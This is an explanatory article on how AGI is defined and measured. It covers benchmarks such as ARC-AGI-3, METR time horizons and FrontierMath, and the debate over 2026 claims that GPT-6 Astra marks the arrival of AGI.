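# Is artificial general intelligence close? Current AI systems, the human brain and the forecasts

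## What would count as artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and the researcher Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book. Researchers now disagree about whether AGI is decades away, a few years away or already here, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AI systems met some older definitions several years ago but still lack faculties essential to others.

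A narrow system, unlike a general one, performs well only on the kind of task its makers built or trained it for. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A person who plays chess well could have spent their years of practice on law or the violin instead. Skill at chess is therefore much stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn the game, since nobody is born knowing it, whereas the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who created it.

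Breadth is separate from level of skill. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, even though they were general.

### Language models, neurons and FLOP/s

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each point in the text, the network produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so the network acquires both. Further rounds of training reward it for following instructions or reaching correct answers. The developers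 then freeze the weights, which are the same for every user. Whatever the model takes in during a conversation stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, and is lost when that context is cleared unless other software saves it. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context.

A neuron is a cell that collects input from many other neurons and sends out a signal of its own when the combined input is strong enough. The human brain has tens of billions of them. The "neurons" in an artificial network are much simpler units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result.

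A neuron signals by sending spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second each. Its spikes all look much alike, so the information is mostly in when they come and how often.

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical when a spike arrives. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. This is a large part of how brains learn, and it is why people compare synapses to the weights in an AI model. Synapses keep changing throughout life, though, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is finished.

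A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A language model that uses all its weights for every token needs about two FLOP per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 100 billion weights that produces ten tokens a second runs at roughly 2 trillion FLOP/s. Researchers also estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s, but a brain does not multiply numbers in this way, so they have to make assumptions to convert the activity of spikes and synapses.

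### Five definitions

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition judges a system by its results, however it works inside. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, approve of that approach, but they point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also worry that the definition depends on deployment. They would count a system's ability to do a job even if the law barred it from doing that job. Taken literally, the charter covers physical jobs such as roofing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI never meant to include them, since it shut its robotics division in 2021. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026)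 describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that give AGI less weight than the charter did.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose classifying AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The performance levels begin at Emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill (for writing English, only people who can write English count), and Superhuman means better than everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is Virtuoso Narrow AI, and the chess program Stockfish is Superhuman Narrow AI. To be rated at a given level of AGI, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning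 new skills. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI, and suggested that Competent AGI comes closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI.

Morris and colleagues do not provide a test to go with their grid. They decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, beyond a guess that it is very high and probably below 100%. The grid's two categories for generality are also crude, since a system that can do five kinds of work may fall in the same category as one that can do five hundred. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore grade generality in five steps, by the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers this dispute in its survey of such criteria.

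Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or hand-built knowledge, and that skill doesn't show how the system would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. His measure takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from the practised ones (generalisation difficulty). His formula divides the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, and averages the result over the tasks. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, the one that needed a hundred games is far more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

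Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Recent reasoning models score close to the maximum on the first version, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer. Harder versions have followed. No ARC score marks the arrival of AGI. Chollet considers general intelligence in an absolute sense an unsound goal, because people don't have it either. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points but poor at finding the longest. He would accept an AI system as "general" if its generality were comparable to a person's over the range of tasks that matter to people.

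In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also define AGI by performance, but they base their measure on tests of human abilities. An AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A total of 100% is AGI. Scoring memory storage separately matters because a high score in mathematics can't make up for a low one there, and the team gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on it. They also say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level"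 AI. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialised know-how that most professions require, so it would meet their definition of AGI but possibly not OpenAI's.

The newest of the five is Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, in which Burnell and colleagues supply some of the testing procedure that the levels paper left out. They list ten faculties, eight of which are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. The list is a hypothesis about what general intelligence needs, and the team expects to revise it.

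The test protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score indicates a particular weakness. The tasks should be private, so that their answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks must also vary in difficulty and format, because some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI systems and quirks of format can inflate a score.

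In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This is a lower standard than the well-educated adult, and it also differs from the skilled adults in the levels paper.

In the third stage, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, with error margins because the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task. A system that falls below the median person on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten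 could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues do not call any of these profiles AGI.

If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. Scores on mental tests correlate, so the real share is larger, but it is still well short of half. A system that beat the median on all ten would be more evenly able than most of the people it is compared with, and it is strange to call a standard "human-level" when most people fail it.

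The tests were also not ready when the framework came out. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named five faculties, half of those on the framework's list, where good evaluations were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They announced $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness, which is the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A history quiz taken with web search mostly tests the system's searching, not its memory, so they want the use of tools decided separately for each test.

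### Bodies, comparison groups and contracts

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees with separating the mental from the physical in this way. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of the field's fallacies. She draws on research into embodied cognition, which holds that human thought depends on perception, action and emotion even when its subject is abstract. If she is right, "cognitive tasks" can't be cleanly separated from physical ones. A system might answer every written question about cooking and still be unable to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.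 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests of AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

Morris and colleagues concede part of this. They write that a body may turn out to be necessary for acquiring some knowledge of the world, which would make it critical to some paths toward AGI without making it part of the definition. That is a good answer if a system needs a body only to learn, but not if thinking and acting are inseparable even after it has learned. A test with no physical tasks could not distinguish between these cases.

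The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that nobody can judge a claim to have built AGI until the claimant has specified the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certifying the result. The choice of comparison group alone can make the standard much easier or harder to meet. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, whereas Emerging AGI only has to equal an unskilled person.

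Aguilera Briones examines in detail the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed under a plain performance definition if everyone accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough. It fails under the definitions based on levels, skill acquisition and the educated-adult profile, and it can't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs. Its main weakness is the phrase "well-educated adult", which sounds like the psychologists' standard but omits their requirement that a system match the adult in every area. These verdicts deserve little weight because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and a single author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. The advice to state a definition first does not depend on the verdicts.

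The term has also mattered financially. Aguilera Briones recounts that, under terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI was achieved. OpenAI would declare that it had been achieved, and an independent panel would verify the declaration. By April 2026 the companies had rewritten the deal so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

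### A prover that forgets

Suppose a system can prove research-level theorems but retains nothing from one day to the next, so a mathematician who corrects one of its habits on Monday must correct it again on Tuesday. If it can only prove theorems, it is too narrow to count as general intelligence, like the chess program. The harder case is a system that can also do, within a single day, anything else an educated adult can do by thinking.

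Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on how well the system does paid work. A worker who needed the same training every morning would not keep most jobs, but employers don't much care where a lesson is stored. A system that can write Monday's correction to a file and read it on Tuesday is AGI under this definition if the method works well enough for it to outperform people at most paid work.

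The system probably falls short of Competent AGI on the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, because they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. But they rate systems on most tasks and leave open whether any particular ones, such as metacognitive tasks, are required. A lenient reading of their criteria could therefore count the system as Competent AGI.

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 90%, which falls short of AGI. Keeping a file of notes might not help, because the team tests each ability separately to catch systems that use workarounds for the abilities they lack.

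If the prover did absorb the lesson on Monday and lost it afterwards, Burnell and colleagues would count that as a failure of memory rather than learning, and would place the prover below the median person on memory. One such weakness is enough to show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The file could change this result, because they test a system together with its built-in tools, as long as the people in the sample may take notes too.

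These facts are not enough to judge the prover by Chollet's definition. However hard the theorems are, the ability to prove them could have come from training data. The forgetting is not decisive either, because skill acquisition in ARC, as *PotARCin* explains, means inferring a rule within a task. It does not include continual learning, the build-up of lasting knowledge after training has ended. To apply the definition, we would need to know how many examples the prover requires before it can handle a kind of problem that is new to it. It is also unclear whether the prover is the right thing to test. In Chollet's scheme, a trained game-playing network with its weights frozen is a "skill program", and the intelligent system is the procedure that generated and trained it. On that reading, the prover is a product of intelligence and not a candidate for it, although a model that picks up new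 rules in context fits the scheme less neatly than a game-playing network does.

### Three senses of "close"

The prover is close to AGI if we measure closeness by counting abilities, since it lacks one in ten. Anyone with a good set of tests can check this kind of closeness today, without a forecast.

People who call AGI close often mean that it is a few years away. Whether it is depends on money, chips and the number of people working on it, as well as on what current systems can already do. "Close" can also mean that few unsolved research problems remain, where a problem is unsolved if nobody knows a method that would work even with ample money and computers.

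The number of abilities a system lacks may not show how long AGI will take. One missing ability could take decades to develop, while several others could be achieved within a year by scaling up a known method. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the work is done. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and they single out learning new skills as the ability that might speed up the rest. Two people could agree on all of the prover's test results and still differ by thirty years about when AGI will arrive, if one thinks lasting memory needs only more engineering and the other thinks it needs a new idea.

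## Are today's systems still narrow?

Unlike a chess program, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, do many different things. OpenAI launched one of them, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists jobs that OpenAI says the model can do, including laying out a printed circuit board, animating a car's transmission and filling in a draft tax return. Axios adds that it is not yet clear whether Astra can do such work in the real world without critical errors.

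A long list of jobs doesn't prove that a system is general. Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that the label "artificial intelligence" makes separate, purpose-built products look like one thing that learns flexibly. She is right about the programs that predict protein structures or play chess, which are separate from chatbots. But a single model does all the jobs on Axios' list. Chollet's objection that a system's skill can come from training data rather than general ability is harder to answer. Answering it requires a test with tasks the developers could not have prepared for.

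### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, which runs the successors to Chollet's grid puzzles, designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on the second version of the puzzles, and the best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Unlike the grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples. Each environment is a small turn-based game, divided into levels, and the player gets no instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms.

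According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. ARC Prize counts a system's actions as well as checking whether it finishes, because a program that tried every possible move might eventually finish without understanding anything. People can solve every game in the set, though this doesn't mean that each person solved every game they tried.

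When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the organisation's paper. In September, on games that ARC Prize does not publish, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through before it acts:

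| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model on the same date, so the gap between them doesn't show progress over time. It suggests that Astra could work out the rules of nearly all the games, and that it scored lower with the Standard harness mostly because it lost its train of thought. When that was preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning. The runs were also about 3.7 times faster.

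The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because the harness treats them all alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing the game doesn't have to start afresh from written notes after every few moves. Neither score measures whether Astra would play better next week for having played today, because its reasoning is preserved only within a game.

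With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but his formula counts all of a system's experience, not just its moves within a game. Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first move. Some of that could have been on similar games, since ARC Prize lets anyone play a few of them. In a separate run with a third harness, which let Astra write and run code, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols in the maze game. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats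 that result as the joint performance of the model and its software.

It is less clear whether Astra's nearest rivals have made the same jump. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published score on the test at the time of the launch.

Recent models have done less well on other tests of abstraction. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tested whether models could extract the key features of data, infer the process that produced it, and predict short sequences. Some newer models did worse than older ones, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The interview dates from June, before Astra, and Zenil measures models against a flawless predictor, a standard no person would meet either. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that each new model is better at every kind of abstraction.

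### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

Most ARC-AGI-3 games are short compared with a working day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person three hours.

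In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon is necessarily shorter, and it is a better guide to whether a model could work unsupervised, since few employers would accept failure half the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks doubles about every four months.

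METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. It needs enough failures to locate the length at which a model starts to fail, and a model that can do most of the longest tasks produces too few. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound. The method also measures depth more than breadth, because METR uses only a few kinds of tasks, all with results it can check.

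AI has also come close to a perfect score on one of the hardest mathematics tests. FrontierMath, by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems, with research-level ones in Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98%, or about one problem missed. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the problem set changed, but errors in the old set can't explain a jump of that size. Skill at mathematics alone wouldn't make a system general, but the same model also plays unfamiliar games and drafts tax returns.

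### Do the abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on mental tests correlate because the tests all draw on one underlying factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether AI models show the same pattern, treating 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

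His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component would explain 100% of the variance if a single number for each model were enough to reconstruct all its scores, and about 20% if the five tests were unrelated. It explained 90%, while in people *g* typically explains 40–60%.

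Part of this strength arises because later models are better at everything, which makes any two tests correlate across a period of rapid progress. But when Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is usually good at coding for its date too. We would not expect this if developers had added narrow skills one by one.

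The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. He found that the common factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising, for instance in coding or long chains of reasoning, but each group has only seven models. A further drop, to 64%, is based on four models and four tests, too few for his significance test. In every group large enough to analyse, that test confirmed only one common factor.

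Krakauer also reports that once he removes the common factor, strength on some tests goes with weakness on others, with an average correlation of -0.24 between the five tests. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but removing the common factor would by itself produce almost the same correlation. If the five tests count equally towards that factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to zero, and if those scores vary equally on every test, their average correlation must be -0.25. The particular pairings he found, such as competition mathematics with graduate science, may still be informative.

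Models' scores might have a common factor because the models share a general ability, or because they all learned from much the same internet text. Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor across 591 models in 2024, preferred to call it general achievement, because the tests they used reward knowledge more than reasoning about new problems. The correlation also doesn't show how high a model's abilities are, or anything about abilities that the benchmarks don't measure, and Krakauer's five core tests are all written exams.

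### The case that AGI is already here

We assume that a person who can discuss a novel and fix a spreadsheet can do much else, and the best-known argument that AGI already exists applies the same reasoning to machines. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Comment published in *Nature* in February, concludes that large language models already have general intelligence. The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego.

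They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they do not require a system to be perfect, master every task, work the way a brain does or surpass people. They think many objections to AGI rest on standards that no individual human could meet.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the central step of the argument, an inference from behaviour: we do not look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, but infer it from what they say and do. No single test decides the matter, and evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The first is literacy and adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's imitation game, where a judge chats by text and tries to tell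 the machine from the human. In a version run in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as achieving gold-medal results at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues say that frontier models have reached both tiers. They don't require the third, revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any humans reach it.

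An olympiad medal shows strong performance in one subject, while the definition covers "almost all cognitive tasks". As with skill at chess, such a result is good evidence of broad ability in a person but may not be in a machine. Krakauer's common factor gives some support for a similar inference in models, but only across written tests. For other kinds of ability, we need direct evidence.

Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. This objection can be tested, and Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, seven months after the Comment, counts against it.

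Another objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard the evidence is mixed. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, notes that a model can say in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass, although probably nobody has asked that question before. But he argues that these apparent world models often fail when examined more closely. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence, since they recorded the objects and rules in a compact algebra of its own, but they only cover small worlds with fixed rules.

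Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no goals of their own with the example of the Oracle of Delphi. They argue that if it always answered questions correctly, it would be intelligent even if it never initiated anything. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly. He suggests that general intelligence may include forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, which an oracle would not do. ARC-AGI-3 tests some of this because the player has to infer the goal, though someone else still decides that the system will play.

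Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story replies, also on Daily Nous, that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, a system without one fails them. Chen and colleagues can avoid this objection by excluding motor skills from "cognitive tasks", as some other definitions do, but then they have to defend the exclusion. Hawking's case doesn't justify it, because he had a body and had learned about the world through it.

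Chen and colleagues give their weakest answer on learning. Critics say that children learn concepts from few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but learning something new from little experience is itself a cognitive task that people can do, so a definition that covers almost all such tasks can't dismiss it as a matter of how a skill was acquired. For learning within a game, ARC-AGI-3 again provides better support than the chess analogy.

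### Is behaviour enough?

Some critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence altogether. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a huge look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Maudlin says that when we attribute intelligence to other people, we also rely on knowing that they have brains like ours and aren't cheating with a phone. We aren't biased if we use that information, or what we know about how engineers built a language model.

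Maudlin is right that background knowledge is relevant, but it can count for or against a system's intelligence. We know that a model does not contain a ready reply for every position in a game its developers have never seen, so if it plays the game well, it is probably not relying on stored answers. The look-up table shows that a system could conceivably behave perfectly without being intelligent, but not whether any system we can actually build is like that.

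In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes when only the human mind is one. We don't fully know how minds produce behaviour, and we formed our concept of intelligence from them. Engineers designed language models, and we know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation of next-token prediction. Vannacci considers that a sufficient explanation of what the models do. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

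People would also fail this condition if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely. The explanation is also incomplete. "It learned to predict tokens" describes a model's training but doesn't tell us what the model can do or how, just as "it evolved to survive and reproduce" doesn't tell us what a brain can do or how. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". The useful part of the letter is its warning that similar outputs can have different causes. For example, a bar exam that predicts how a human will perform as a lawyer may predict much less about a model that has read thousands of bar exams.

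Bender has a more specific reason for doubt, which she and Alexander Koller set out in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish the form of language, the marks or sounds, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. They argue that a system that has only seen form cannot learn meaning from it. In their example, two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

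Whether this applies to frontier models depends on whether they learn from form alone, and whether text contains enough of the world's structure for a system to work out how sticks behave. Many models now take in images as well as text, and developers also train them on the results of their actions, such as whether a program they wrote runs. On the second question, the model correctly answered Vafa's stacking question, which resembles the octopus's predicament. Someone who thinks that meaning requires contact with the things themselves can accept all of this and still deny that the model understands, but most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do rather than whether it understands.

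*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing an AI system with one isolated person leaves out most of it. This is a fair point against claims that AI is about to surpass humanity, but a weaker one against Chen and colleagues, who compare models with individuals.

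### "AGI has arrived"

The companies' claims in September were much less careful than the philosophers'. At a briefing before Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In an interview he went further, giving his personal view: "I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

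Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. In his post, Huang said that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to develop Astra, and he called for another 400,000. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently said AGI didn't matter. The commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look at the evidence instead of relying on the announcement.

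The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, ranging from the imitation game to Nilsson's Employment Test, which requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid for.

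The comparison found a good deal of strong evidence but also many gaps. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and Astra has not been directly evaluated on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to say which of these are below human level without human results under the same conditions, but they show that Astra does not match its near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath on every test.

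The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The Next Web reported that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by that unreleased model and cautioned that those without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Because a different model wrote them, the manuscripts are not evidence of what Astra can do.

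One proposed test is a bet that Marcus, a prominent sceptic, made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them. A reader of the bet objected that three of the tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that passes eight tasks must succeed at at least one of these three. Nearly everyone alive would fail this test, so failing it is weak evidence that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

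A low enough bar can produce the opposite verdict. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accepts the claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester had forecast a first stage of "competent AGI" for 2026 to 2030. It describes a system at that stage as one that works within a specific domain under close supervision and cannot reliably fill the gaps in its own knowledge. This may well describe Astra, but "within a specific domain" is close to what "narrow" usually means.

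ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most striking number in OpenAI's announcement, does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September while calling the result a major milestone. The games are small and closed, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal, so they lack most of the complexity of the real world. A saturated test shows only that a system has the abilities the test measures, and it no longer distinguishes a system that barely reached the top from one that could have gone far beyond it.

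In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says the definition in OpenAI's own charter exposes serious flaws in the company's claims. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't, though this is a prediction, not a test result.

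## What can people do that these systems cannot yet do reliably?

One way to find out is to give AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with two models, testing each of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Many of the tasks are easy for an adult. One is to work out whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window, and another is to recall the name of a person met the day before.

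| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Inferring hidden rules |
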